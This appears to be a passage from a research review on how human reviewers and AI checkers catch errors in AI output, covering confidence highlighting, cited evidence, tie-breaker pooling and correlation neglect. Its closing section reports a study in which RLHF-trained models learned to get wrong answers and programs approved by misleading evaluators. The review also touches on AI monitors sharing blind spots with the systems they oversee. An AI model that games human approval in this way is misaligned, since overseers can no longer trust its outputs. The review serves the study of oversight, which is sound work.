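The second experiment gave 120 people AI answers with or without coloured figures. The model had assigned a probability of 50% or less to the figures marked in red, and some participants also saw the other figures marked in green. When the AI was wrong, 26% of people without colours chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. The colours had little effect on accuracy when the AI was right.

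People's follow-up questions suggest that the colours did more than make them generally suspicious. Among people who put the whole comparison to the AI in their first question, those without colours asked a useful follow-up in 2 of 19 cases when the answer was right and in 2 of 19 when it was wrong. Those with colours did so in 5 of 24 cases when it was right and 15 of 31 when it was wrong. Treating a follow-up as a rejection gives a d' of zero without colours and about 0.8 with them. Showing the small figure in red often led people to check, which the figure alone had not been enough to do.

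Spatharioti and colleagues arranged for the model's errors to carry low confidence. They gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question of the final task, so correct figures were mostly green and wrong ones often red. The experiment shows that people will act on a colour that tracks errors, but it did not test whether a model's own probabilities usually track errors.

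Highlighting the code that a model was least likely to generate may not help programmers correct it. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), 30 programmers corrected code written by OpenAI's Codex model, with ten minutes for each of three tasks. Each programmer worked once without highlights, once with highlights on the pieces of code that Codex had been least likely to generate, and once with highlights on the pieces that an "edit model" predicted programmers were most likely to change.

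| | No highlights | Low generation probability | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, capped at 10 minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted code that programmers changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| The same code, changed without highlights | – | 23% | 47% |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit model than with generation probabilities, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The table's last row measures validity by what programmers changed without any highlights. They changed 47% of the code that the edit model would have marked, but only 23% of the code with low generation probability, which is close to the rate for code in general.

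Low probability is a poor guide to errors in code because a correct program can take many forms. A programmer can give a variable almost any name, so each name is improbable, even a good one. Highlights based on generation probability often marked names and ordinary commands that were correct, while missing some obvious mistakes. One participant said they ignored the highlights because there were so many.

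Vasconcelos and colleagues built the edit model by giving the same three pieces of code to other programmers and recording what they changed. A real product could not have these corrections in advance. It would have to predict edits to new code from records of how programmers changed other suggestions, and would presumably be less accurate.

### Errors without a mark

Suppose a report contains 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, and a highlighter marks six of the wrong claims and nine of the correct ones. A reviewer who checks the 15 marked claims finds six errors, whereas one who checks 15 claims at random would find one or two. If the highlighter marked wrong and correct claims at the same rate, the marked claims would also contain only one or two errors, and the highlighting would just distract the reviewer.

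The good highlighter still marks only six of the ten errors. If highlighting leads reviewers to read only the marked text, it can help a hurried reviewer who would otherwise have found three errors but harm a careful one who would have found eight. Even after catching all six marked errors, the careful reviewer must find two of the unmarked ones to do as well as before.

*SpanUQ* (2026), which introduces a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that readers may assume unmarked text has been checked. It also explains why some of the worst errors will be unmarked. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to generate an answer several times and see how much the versions differ, so a false claim that the model repeats every time gets a very low uncertainty score. The DeepMind checker's confidence also measures agreement between runs, so it has the same weakness. Highlights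 also can't show omissions, such as the urgent warning missing from a doctor's draft reply.

There is less evidence than one might expect that people neglect unmarked text. Vasconcelos's programmers left 87.1% of unmarked code unchanged when the edit model chose the highlights, compared with 79.3% of all code when there were no highlights. The paper reports this difference as highly significant. But the 79.3% includes the faulty code that the edit model would have marked. Without that code, the figure is about 87%, so the highlights apparently did not affect how often programmers changed the rest.

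One task contained an unmarked error. The code was meant to convert numbers to base 7 but added an extra zero, which the edit model highlighted. Deleting the zero made the code pass every test the programmers could run, but it still failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine programmers who saw this highlight stopped there, as did three of the ten who saw other highlights and two of the eleven who saw none. These numbers are too small to show whether the highlight contributed to their stopping.

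Later studies give a mixed picture of how useful highlights are:

- Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had 42 professional translators correct machine translations with four kinds of highlighting. The results for error highlights made by people and by software differed only modestly, and how well highlights worked depended heavily on the subject, the language and the translator's speed.
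- *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found that people were less likely to adopt a model's numerical estimate outright when its uncertain words were highlighted. A plain disclaimer had a similar effect, so highlights may work partly as a general warning.
- In *HoT* (2025), the highlights marked supporting facts instead of doubtful ones. They helped 63 students verify AI answers faster. The paper also cites earlier research in which poor highlights reduced accuracy.

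People's preferences about displays are a poor substitute for such tests. Participants in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) preferred a version that coloured every phrase by how factual it was. But the researchers wrote both the answer and its scores by hand, and they measured trust and perceived ease of checking, so the preference is weak evidence of how a real, fallible scoring system would perform.

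Automatic flags can often be wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested four versions of a system that answers questions about European heart guidelines. An automatic check raised 606 flags for invented content, but only 284 (47%) were genuine. Items flagged in all four versions were genuine errors 56% of the time, compared with 26% for items flagged in just one. A display could therefore give repeated flags a stronger colour. But four flags are probably not four independent warnings, because the versions presumably share many weaknesses, and the checks on them may too. Two-thirds of the confirmed errors involved a wrong numerical threshold or a change in the strength or logic of a recommendation, which are easy to overlook in fluent text.

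Highlighting contradictions within the answer may be more promising. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanations were inconsistent, and proposed software to detect and highlight such inconsistencies. Readers can judge a contradiction for themselves, whereas a red number shows only that the software has flagged a possible error. But highlighting contradictions would also leave some errors unmarked, because a wrong answer can be consistent.

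### Cited help in reviewing court cases

In a default judgment, a court rules for the party that brought a case because the other side did not respond. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes to check whether each debt-collection request meets more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had other faults that required the creditor to amend the request.

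The researchers then tested an AI assistant with 66 law students, who each reviewed 12 cases after 80 minutes of training. In half of the reviews, students saw the assistant's verdict on each requirement, with a short explanation and quotes or tables from the case file. The software included only quotes and tables it could find in the original documents, and students could open the page to see each one in context.

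On average, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 26%. The published rates for each requirement can be converted back into counts:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet requirements that students rejected, of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Met requirements that students rejected, of 1,339 | 145 | 77 |
| d' | 1.92 | 2.58 |
| c | 0.28 | 0.28 |

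The students became better at telling met from unmet requirements, but their overall readiness to reject did not change. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The evidence for a rise in hits is weaker, because six of the eight extra hits involved the same requirement, that the request must not exceed what the original complaint asked for.

Verdicts and reasons did not help the DeepMind raters, but in the court task they were part of a display that did help. The AI's accuracy could explain the difference. The court assistant was right on about 93% of requirements and unaided students on about 88%, so its verdicts deserved a lot of weight, whereas the verdicts shown to the DeepMind raters were right only 60.5% of the time. The court task also suited citations, because the answers to most questions were in about 55 pages of documents. Students gained most on requirements that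 involved finding a particular fact, such as the debtor's last known address, which takes far less time to check when quoted than to find.

Students with the assistant were right about 94% of the time, roughly one point better than the assistant alone, but the difference was not significant. They corrected most of the assistant's mistakes but followed it into error in some cases that unaided students had judged correctly. Worledge and colleagues did not test the quotes without the verdicts, so nobody knows which part of the display helped, or whether students shown only the quotes would have followed fewer mistakes.

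The unaided students, who had a checklist and ten minutes per case, were probably a harder baseline to beat than the court's own practice. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds the researchers examined, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. But court staff have much more experience than the students, and the DeepMind results give some reason to expect that experienced reviewers will benefit less. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which could also show whether people check the quotes less often once they are used to the assistant.

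### Longer accounts of the work

AI agents often submit an account of how they reached an answer, listing the sources they consulted and the checks they made. A thorough-sounding account might make a reviewer careless, or it might give the reviewer more statements to doubt. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested both possibilities using only AI models as reviewers, so the study is evidence about automated review, not human review.

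Five models judged restaurant recommendations that had to meet several criteria, such as a low price, good food and good service. Half of the recommendations violated one criterion, and the models could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers kept the recommendation and reviews the same but varied the description of how the recommendation was made, from none to eight steps. When the recommendation was wrong, the eight-step description included a false claim that the violated criterion had been double-checked.

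The models caught at least 99% of the flawed recommendations with every kind of account. But when the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the models also rejected 39% of the sound recommendations with no account and 60% with the longest. The criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while sensitivity (d') stayed roughly level, at 2.42 and 2.68. With so few misses, though, these d' values depend heavily on the correction for extreme rates. The models missed nothing at the detailed level, but Chen and colleagues calculate that the extra rejections would be worthwhile only if a miss were about 15 times as bad as a false alarm, assuming half of the recommendations are flawed.

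Longer accounts affected some models much more than others. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next rejected 58% of sound recommendations with no account and 96% with the longest, whereas the rates for two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Adding the restaurant's name to each review led all five models to reject fewer sound recommendations. Qwen3-Next's rate with the longest account fell from 96% to 65%. Without names, about 60% of the reasons the models gave for wrongly rejecting a recommendation were that they could not tell which restaurant a review was about. That reason disappeared when names were added, but longer accounts still led three of the five models to reject more sound recommendations.

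People may not react in the same way. Raters in the DeepMind study shifted in the opposite direction, becoming more willing to agree with the AI when they saw its reasons and verdicts. People may also skim a long account, or read it instead of the evidence. Labelling each piece of evidence with its subject seems sensible for human reviewers too, since they would also struggle to interpret a complaint about prices without knowing what it referred to. The study also didn't test whether a persuasive account can hide a flaw that is hard to see, because the decisive review was always visible.

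### What reviewers asked for

The experiments so far tested displays that researchers had designed. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, instead asked potential reviewers what they wanted. In four workshops, 12 people with experience of grading in computer science or psychology oversaw an AI that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. They then designed paper mock-ups of a better interface.

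Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, but they soon found this inefficient and frustrating. Some then concentrated on unusual answers and on tests with full marks or none, where they expected the AI to do worse. One looked mainly for students the AI had failed unfairly, reasoning that strict marking harms students but extra points do not. In signal detection terms, this participant set a lower criterion for the error they considered more harmful. They also found the work more satisfying than the others did.

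All four groups wanted to sort or filter the tests, and three asked for the AI's confidence. One participant would "start with the things that AI has the lowest confidence in". The routing results support this request, as long as confidence tracks accuracy, as it did for the DeepMind checker. Sorting has an advantage over strict routing because reviewers can still open the confident cases, but those with limited time may never reach them without a reason to. Checking a random sample of confident cases would give some protection against errors that the AI makes with high confidence.

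Participants also asked the AI to explain its marks and to highlight the decisive parts of each answer. The experiments provide stronger support for pointing reviewers to relevant passages than for giving them explanations. Quoted evidence helped the new raters at DeepMind, and cited passages were part of the display that helped the law students. Adding the AI's reasons and verdict is reasonable when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, but reviewers most want to see the cases where this is least likely. An interface could show only the relevant passages for uncertain answers and add the AI's reasons for the others, or it could ask for the reviewer's own mark first. Jain and colleagues tried varying the display with the level of confidence, but this did not improve on using a single kind of display.

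Some groups wanted a chatbot or an animated penguin they could talk to as a colleague and share responsibility with. None of the experiments in this section tested this. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may encourage bias and over-reliance, and earlier evidence from simulated drone attacks suggests that people already feel slightly less responsible when an AI advises them. Some groups also asked to discuss odd answers with other graders, which carries less of this risk because another person may notice something that both the AI and the first grader missed.

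Two groups left out the button for accepting individual tests because it tempted them to grade everything again. They preferred a single button to finish the whole task. A single button might well make the work more bearable, but the software would no longer record whether a grader had judged an answer sound or never opened it. An employer who later found a wrong mark could not tell whether to improve the display or the order in which graders saw the answers. A log of which answers each grader opened would preserve that information without restoring the button.

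Faas and colleagues turned the requests into 12 design considerations, including variety, a clear role, feedback on the effect of one's corrections and a manageable workload. They did not measure how many of the AI's errors participants found, so the workshops are better evidence about what makes reviewing tolerable than about what makes it accurate. Participants wanted to see how their corrections changed, for example, the distribution of marks, but such figures leave out the errors they missed. To estimate how many errors reviewers miss, an employer would need to plant some wrong marks or have a second person grade a sample independently.

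## Pooling human and AI judgments by a fixed rule

Reviewers who see an AI's verdict must decide each time how far to trust it, and in most of the experiments so far they did so imperfectly. An organisation can instead collect the human and AI judgments separately and combine them by a rule chosen in advance. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied one such rule in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI judge the same case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

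The researchers reanalysed ten existing datasets, with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people, in which people had judged cases both with and without AI advice. To simulate the tie-breaker, they formed every possible pair of people who had judged the same case alone.

| Task | AI accuracy | Advantage of the tie-breaker over advice, in percentage points | Cases that need a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
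| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.7 | 49% |
| Rearrest of offenders | 67% | 5.8 | 38% |
| Skin lesions (20 dermatologists) | 83% | 4.7 | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 | 42% |
| Skin lesions (109 dermatologists) | 80% | 3.3 | 33% |
| News headlines | 52% | 3.0 | 48% |
| Colonoscopy videos, experts | 79% | 2.2 | 20% |
| Tone of book reviews | 84% | 2.2 | 22% |
| Colonoscopy videos, non-experts | 79% | 1.1 | 25% |
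| Tone of beer reviews | 84% | 0.3 | 30% |

The tie-breaker did better than advice in all ten datasets, though in four of them (headlines, beer reviews, the smaller skin study and the non-expert colonoscopies) the advantage could be due to chance. Berger and colleagues put the pooled advantage at 4.45 points. That figure depends heavily on the rearrest data, which make up 1,983 of the 3,220 cases. The unweighted average across the ten datasets is 3.4 points.

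The tie-breaker also needs 1.2 to 1.5 people per case instead of one. The first person has to do the whole task without help, so the AI saves that person no time.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose that each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and that their errors are independent. The tie-breaker method is then right with probability

pq + p²(1 − q) + pq(1 − p)

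The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right, the second covers cases where only the AI is wrong, and the third covers cases where only the first person is wrong. With people who are 70% accurate and an AI that is 80% accurate, the sum is 0.560 + 0.098 + 0.168, or 82.6%. The first person and the AI disagree in 38% of cases, so the method needs 1.38 people per case on average.

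Now suppose that one person answers, sees the AI's advice and can change their mind. If they accept a share A of the right advice that contradicts them and a share W of the wrong advice, and never abandon an answer that the AI shares, they are right with probability

pq + p(1 − q)(1 − W) + (1 − p)qA

With A at 60% and W at 40%, this gives 0.560 + 0.084 + 0.144, or 78.8%, which is slightly worse than the AI alone. The two methods differ only in how they settle the 38% of cases where there is disagreement. The second person gets 70% of these right, compared with 60% for the advised person.

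The ranking reverses when the person judges the advice better. Someone who accepts 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice reaches 86.4% accuracy without a second person. The methods tie at 70% and 30%, which corresponds to a d' of 1.05 for telling right advice from wrong. The person who accepts 60% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice has a d' of 0.51. They could gain by deferring more, since the AI is right in 63% of the disagreements, but even the best cut-off for accepting advice would raise their accuracy only to 80.7%.

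The method works badly when people are much less accurate than the AI. In the hotel-review data, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. A tie-breaker who is right 51% of the time is little better than a coin toss, and the formula gives an overall accuracy of only 69%. In the same data, people who saw the AI's verdicts with a statement of its accuracy beat the tie-breaker by 6 points.

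That result comes from a further comparison with 16 versions of AI advice that included explanations or other information. Berger and colleagues found the tie-breaker more accurate than 11 of them, about as accurate as two, and less accurate than three, all of which involved hotel reviews. Three of the 11 favorable comparisons mean little, because the people in those versions saw explanations but not the AI's verdict.

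### How people settle disagreements

In the ten datasets, people who received advice seldom changed their minds. When the AI contradicted them, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. If rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit, d' is about 0.43 and the criterion is about −0.63, so they were poor at telling good advice from bad and too ready to reject both.

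*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves that a human-AI team that never overturns an answer both members agree on can outperform each of them only if two conditions hold. When the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the person must be right more than half the time, and when it sides with the AI against the person, the AI must be right more than half the time. In three of seven clinical studies, doctors with AI support outperformed both unaided doctors and the AI alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, who overruled it wrongly 1,339 times and rightly 1,019 times.

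In the four unsuccessful studies, doctors who were wrong adopted the AI's right answer only 34% of the time, the same share as in Berger's datasets, while doctors who were right kept their answer 86% of the time. These counts, from Campagner and colleagues, suggest that the doctors failed to benefit mainly because they ignored good advice. Campagner and colleagues instead call the result a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

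The second person in the tie-breaker method sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but also in 53% of those where it was wrong. The method still improves accuracy because disagreements where the AI was right were more common (21% of all cases) than those where it was wrong (13%).

These figures imply that the second person and the AI were each right in about 62% of disagreements, so letting the AI decide every case would have worked equally well on average. An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), tested the method on six datasets and found it less accurate than the AI alone in all of them. The researchers keep people involved partly for legal and ethical reasons, since under this rule at least one person has always reached the final answer independently.

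A good tie-breaker can improve on this average. In five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues sorted people into thirds by their unaided accuracy. The method beat advice by 6 to 17 points when the second person came from the top third, depending on the first person's skill, but did 1 to 3 points worse when the second person came from the bottom third. The ranking used the same judgments as the simulated tie-breaks, so some people in the top third were just lucky, and the true gap is smaller. Having the best reviewers break ties still makes sense, because they then see only the disputed cases.

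### How overlap reduces the benefit

If people's errors were independent of the AI's, the second person would be about equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong. The drop from 71% to 47% when the AI was wrong suggests that cases that mislead the AI also tend to mislead people. With independent errors, people and an AI as accurate as those in the ten datasets would reach roughly 80% accuracy with a tie-breaker, rather than the 77% the figures imply.

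Signal detection theory shows what overlap costs. Take two equally good cues whose random errors have a correlation of r. Adding them doubles the distance between flawed and sound outputs, to 2d'. It also raises the variance from 1 to 2(1 + r), because errors that the cues share do not cancel out. Dividing the distance by the square root of the variance gives

d' combined = d' × √(2 / (1 + r))

If two cues each have a d' of 1, combining them gives a d' of 1.41 when their errors are independent, 1.15 when their errors are correlated at 0.5, and 1 when their errors are perfectly correlated. If flawed and sound outputs are equally common, accuracy is 69% with one cue, 76% with two independent cues and 72% with two cues correlated at 0.5, so the correlation removes more than half of the gain from adding the second cue.

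Overlap matters even more for rare faults. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. Suppose instead that their flags are independent for sick patients, but that when one flags a healthy patient, the other has a 20% chance of doing the same. Two flags then imply a probability of only about 20%, so a doctor who still believed 83% would treat many healthy people.

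### Counting the same evidence twice

That doctor's mistake is correlation neglect. With two equally good cues whose correlation is r, someone who assumes independence overstates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by a factor of 1 + r. If r is 0.5, evidence that really favours a flaw by 4.3 to 1 seems to favour it by 9 to 1.

Correlation neglect does not always change the decision. If flawed and sound outputs are equally common and the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the reviewer should reject whenever the evidence favours a flaw at all, and double counting does not change which side the evidence favours. When 10% of outputs are flawed, the evidence must favour a flaw by 9 to 1 to justify rejection, and a reviewer with correlation neglect will reject outputs that have only a 32% chance of being flawed. When missing a flaw is very harmful, the same mistake can make a reviewer accept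 too readily, because two overlapping signs that an output is sound look like independent confirmation.

Experiments confirm that many people count evidence twice. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), participants estimated an unknown number from several reports. For some participants the reports were independent, while for others one initial signal also fed into the other reports. Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0 (corrected fully for the repetition) to 1 (ignored it). The median was 0.68 with repeated signals and 0.05 with independent ones. Higher stakes barely changed the median for repeated signals (0.65), but a simpler version of the task lowered it to zero. People may therefore be able to correct for repetition when they can easily see where each report came from.

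Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists also treat an AI's prediction as independent of their own information. In their experiment, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. The radiologists also gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

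### When to withhold the AI's advice

Someone who combines evidence perfectly can never lose by seeing more of it. Amin and colleagues show that someone with correlation neglect can. In their model, a person estimates a quantity from three sources: background knowledge, their own evidence and the AI's. Each source has a precision (b, h and a), which measures how much information it contains. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the person weights each source by its precision but assumes that they are independent, the expected squared error is

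1/T + 2λa/T², where T = b + h + a

The first term is the error the person would make if the sources were independent, and the second is the error added by overlap. Without the AI, the error is 1/(b + h). Advice therefore always helps if the person already has less than half of the AI's evidence. If the person already has more than half, advice helps only when the AI's precision exceeds (b + h)(2λ − 1).

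If b and h are both 1 and the overlap is 0.7, the organisation should withhold the advice when the AI's precision is below 0.8, show it between 0.8 and 1.06, and let the AI decide alone above 1.06. If the overlap is 0.3 instead, it should show the advice at any precision up to 2.19 and let the AI decide alone above that. The harm from showing weak advice can be quite small. At an overlap of 0.7 and a precision of 0.4, showing it raises the expected squared error from 0.500 to 0.514.

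*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) later extended the same researchers' model to yes-or-no decisions and added the person's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 gives the AI's evidence full weight, and 0.5 gives it half. For someone who ignores overlap completely, weak advice does harm only if the overlap exceeds 1 − trust/2. Low trust therefore partly protects against double counting, but it also wastes the evidence of a strong AI, so the AI alone overtakes the combination sooner.

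Kong and colleagues estimated these quantities from ChatBench, a study in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The AI raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%, even though people gave its evidence only 0.285 of the ideal weight. At that level of trust, advice could do harm only if the overlap exceeded 0.86. The estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, so withholding the advice would have been a serious mistake.

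The analysis rejects complete correlation neglect, but there was too little overlap to estimate how much people corrected for it. Overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and about zero in moral reasoning. We therefore can't infer from these data how reviewers behave when they and the AI look at the same scan or document.

Undertrust reduced accuracy more with the stronger model. People with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. They followed it in 70% of disagreements. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and was right 87.7% of the time. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than people using their own judgment. The researchers suggest that people could read Llama's answer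 and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do. A fixed rule may therefore suit a strong AI better than a weak one whose mistakes people can see.

### A broader test of routing

Confidence-based routing avoids double counting because only one of the two judgments decides each case. It added 1.6 percentage points to the AI's accuracy in the DeepMind fact-checking experiments, but much less in a broader test. For the broader test, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues collected 1,886 questions from nine sources (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026). The questions covered specialist knowledge, factual claims, long texts and detecting deception, including sabotage by AI agents. More than 420 people recruited online answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

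The researchers left out one source of questions that the AI had nearly mastered and tested routing on the other 952 questions. The AI was right on 68.9% of them, and the majority vote of people was right on 49.9%. The best routing methods reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, or about four questions. The researchers estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small.

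Routing could improve accuracy only a little, since the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. A perfect router would have reached about 78% accuracy. The actual router achieved almost none of this gain because the AI's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. In the deception tasks, that confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet people could contribute to these tasks because they were good at noticing social manipulation and signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at finding technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations.

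Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with questions on which the AI had low confidence. Participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on the others, though the 5.3-point increase was not statistically significant.

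The researchers interpret this difference as over-reliance. But people did no worse with help on questions the AI got wrong, and may have done slightly better, so the wrong suggestions did not mislead them overall. We would expect the larger gain on the other questions from anyone who gives a useful adviser some weight. The researchers also observed that participants fixed on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was right, which is better evidence of a problem.

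Another method split each question into smaller ones and gave people the ones the AI was unsure about. It helped with long texts and web searches but not with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the AI produced questions about gardening but none about whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously, so even a person who answered them all perfectly had no chance to report the deception.

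The participants were not experts. Specialists might well be right on more of the questions that the AI gets wrong, but a stronger model would get fewer questions wrong.

### Pooling several reviewers

When several reviewers check the same output, the voting rule affects both sensitivity and the criterion. The table assumes independent reviewers who each reject 70% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones, the same rates as the reviewer in the first section.

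| Rule for rejecting an output | Flawed outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer rejects it | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Both of two reviewers reject it | 49% | 1% | 2.30 | 1.18 |
| Either of two reviewers rejects it | 91% | 19% | 2.22 | −0.23 |
| Two reviewers vote and a third breaks ties | 78% | 3% | 2.70 | 0.56 |

An AI can take one of the places in the last row. The organisation can then move between the other rules by changing the AI's cut-off, as Berger and colleagues point out in their earlier paper. One person's rejection is enough if the AI flags every output, while both people must reject if it flags none. Settings in between give intermediate results, so an organisation can make the procedure stricter or more lenient without retraining anyone.

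Majority voting makes detection worse when most reviewers miss the flaw. Only five of the 20 physicians in the simulated inbox corrected the reply that described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. If three such physicians voted independently, a majority would catch the error only 16% of the time, compared with 25% for one physician. If one objection were enough to flag the reply, the three would catch the error 58% of the time but would also raise more false alarms. For dangerous flaws with weak cues, one objection should therefore at least trigger a closer look.

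Votes also discard how sure each person is. *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* (2017) notes that two equally good people who vote and settle ties by a coin toss are no more accurate than one. To do better, they have to share their confidence. In an experiment by Bahrami and colleagues (2010), two people looked for a striped patch with slightly different contrast in one of two brief displays. They answered separately, then discussed the case if they disagreed. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* (2012) reports that the pairs' joint decisions were significantly better than the better partner's.

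Bahrami's explanation is that each partner conveys how strong their evidence is relative to their own noise, and the stronger evidence wins. The pair's sensitivity is then

d' pair = (d'₁ + d'₂) / √2

This is the same as the uniform weighting in the dot experiments, which is almost ideal for partners with a d' of 1.5 and 2.0. But partners with a d' of 0.5 and 2.0 reach only 1.77 together, so the better partner should work alone. The pair beats its better partner only if the weaker one's d' is at least 41% of the stronger one's.

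Confidence weighting works only if confidence tracks accuracy. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026) notes that partners' confidence ratings drift towards each other over repeated trials, which could hide a difference in ability. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) cites earlier research that found discussion increased errors more in overconfident pairs than in others. It also cites evidence that confidence reflects how likely a person is to repeat an answer, rather than how likely the answer is to be right. If a fluent draft leads every reviewer to the same wrong conclusion, they can all be confident, and weighting by confidence will strengthen the error.

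Discussion can also do harm. In the brain-computer interface study, people searched realistic images for a target, and those who could communicate in pairs made many more errors than those who worked alone. The researchers got better results by keeping people apart and estimating each person's confidence from brain signals and response times. An ordinary workplace could keep judgments separate by recording each reviewer's verdict and confidence before any discussion.

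Adding reviewers cannot remove a shared blind spot. For n equally good reviewers whose evidence has a correlation of r, the combined sensitivity is

d' × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

If each reviewer has a d' of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, three reviewers together reach a d' of 1.22 and ten reach 1.35. The total stays below 1.41, the d' of two independent reviewers, no matter how many more join. Adding a reviewer who makes different mistakes is therefore usually better than adding another similar one.

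An AI can be that different reviewer. In five of the six datasets in Berger's earlier paper, people's judgments correlated more strongly with one another than with the AI's. The tie-breaker method beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points across the six datasets and used 28 to 44% fewer human judgments.

But those AIs judged skin lesions, videos and forecasts, not the work of another AI. Xu and colleagues warn that an AI overseer may share blind spots with the system it monitors. An organisation can test for shared blind spots by giving its reviewers and its AI checker the same planted errors. If each misses 30% of the errors and their misses are independent, about 9% should slip past both. If 25% slip past both, the second check adds little, however accurate it looks on its own.

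## Judging outputs from models trained on human approval

A second reviewer adds little if both reviewers rely on a cue that no longer indicates quality. Training a model on people's approval can make a cue uninformative, because it also rewards wrong outputs that look right. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), another model learns to predict people's ratings, and developers adjust the first model to earn high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge outputs from the same models before and after RLHF.

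### Evaluators before and after training

In the first task, a small language model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, were given the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, another small model wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging. They stated their confidence that the output was correct, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval, so "unsure" counted as rejection.

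The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, one using a task-specific reward that imitated people who had judged similar arguments, and the other using a general reward from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two replies. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests. This reward correlated more strongly with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

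| Before → after training | Answers, task-specific reward | Answers, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluations that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Approximate d' | 0.4 → −0.4 | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.9 → 0.3 |
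| Approximate c | 0.0 → 0.2 | 0.2 → 0.6 | −0.1 → 0.1 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The d' and c values are rough calculations from the two rows above them, assuming that half the answers and 35% of the programs were correct throughout. The wrong-approval rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The reported changes in approval imply similar values of d'.

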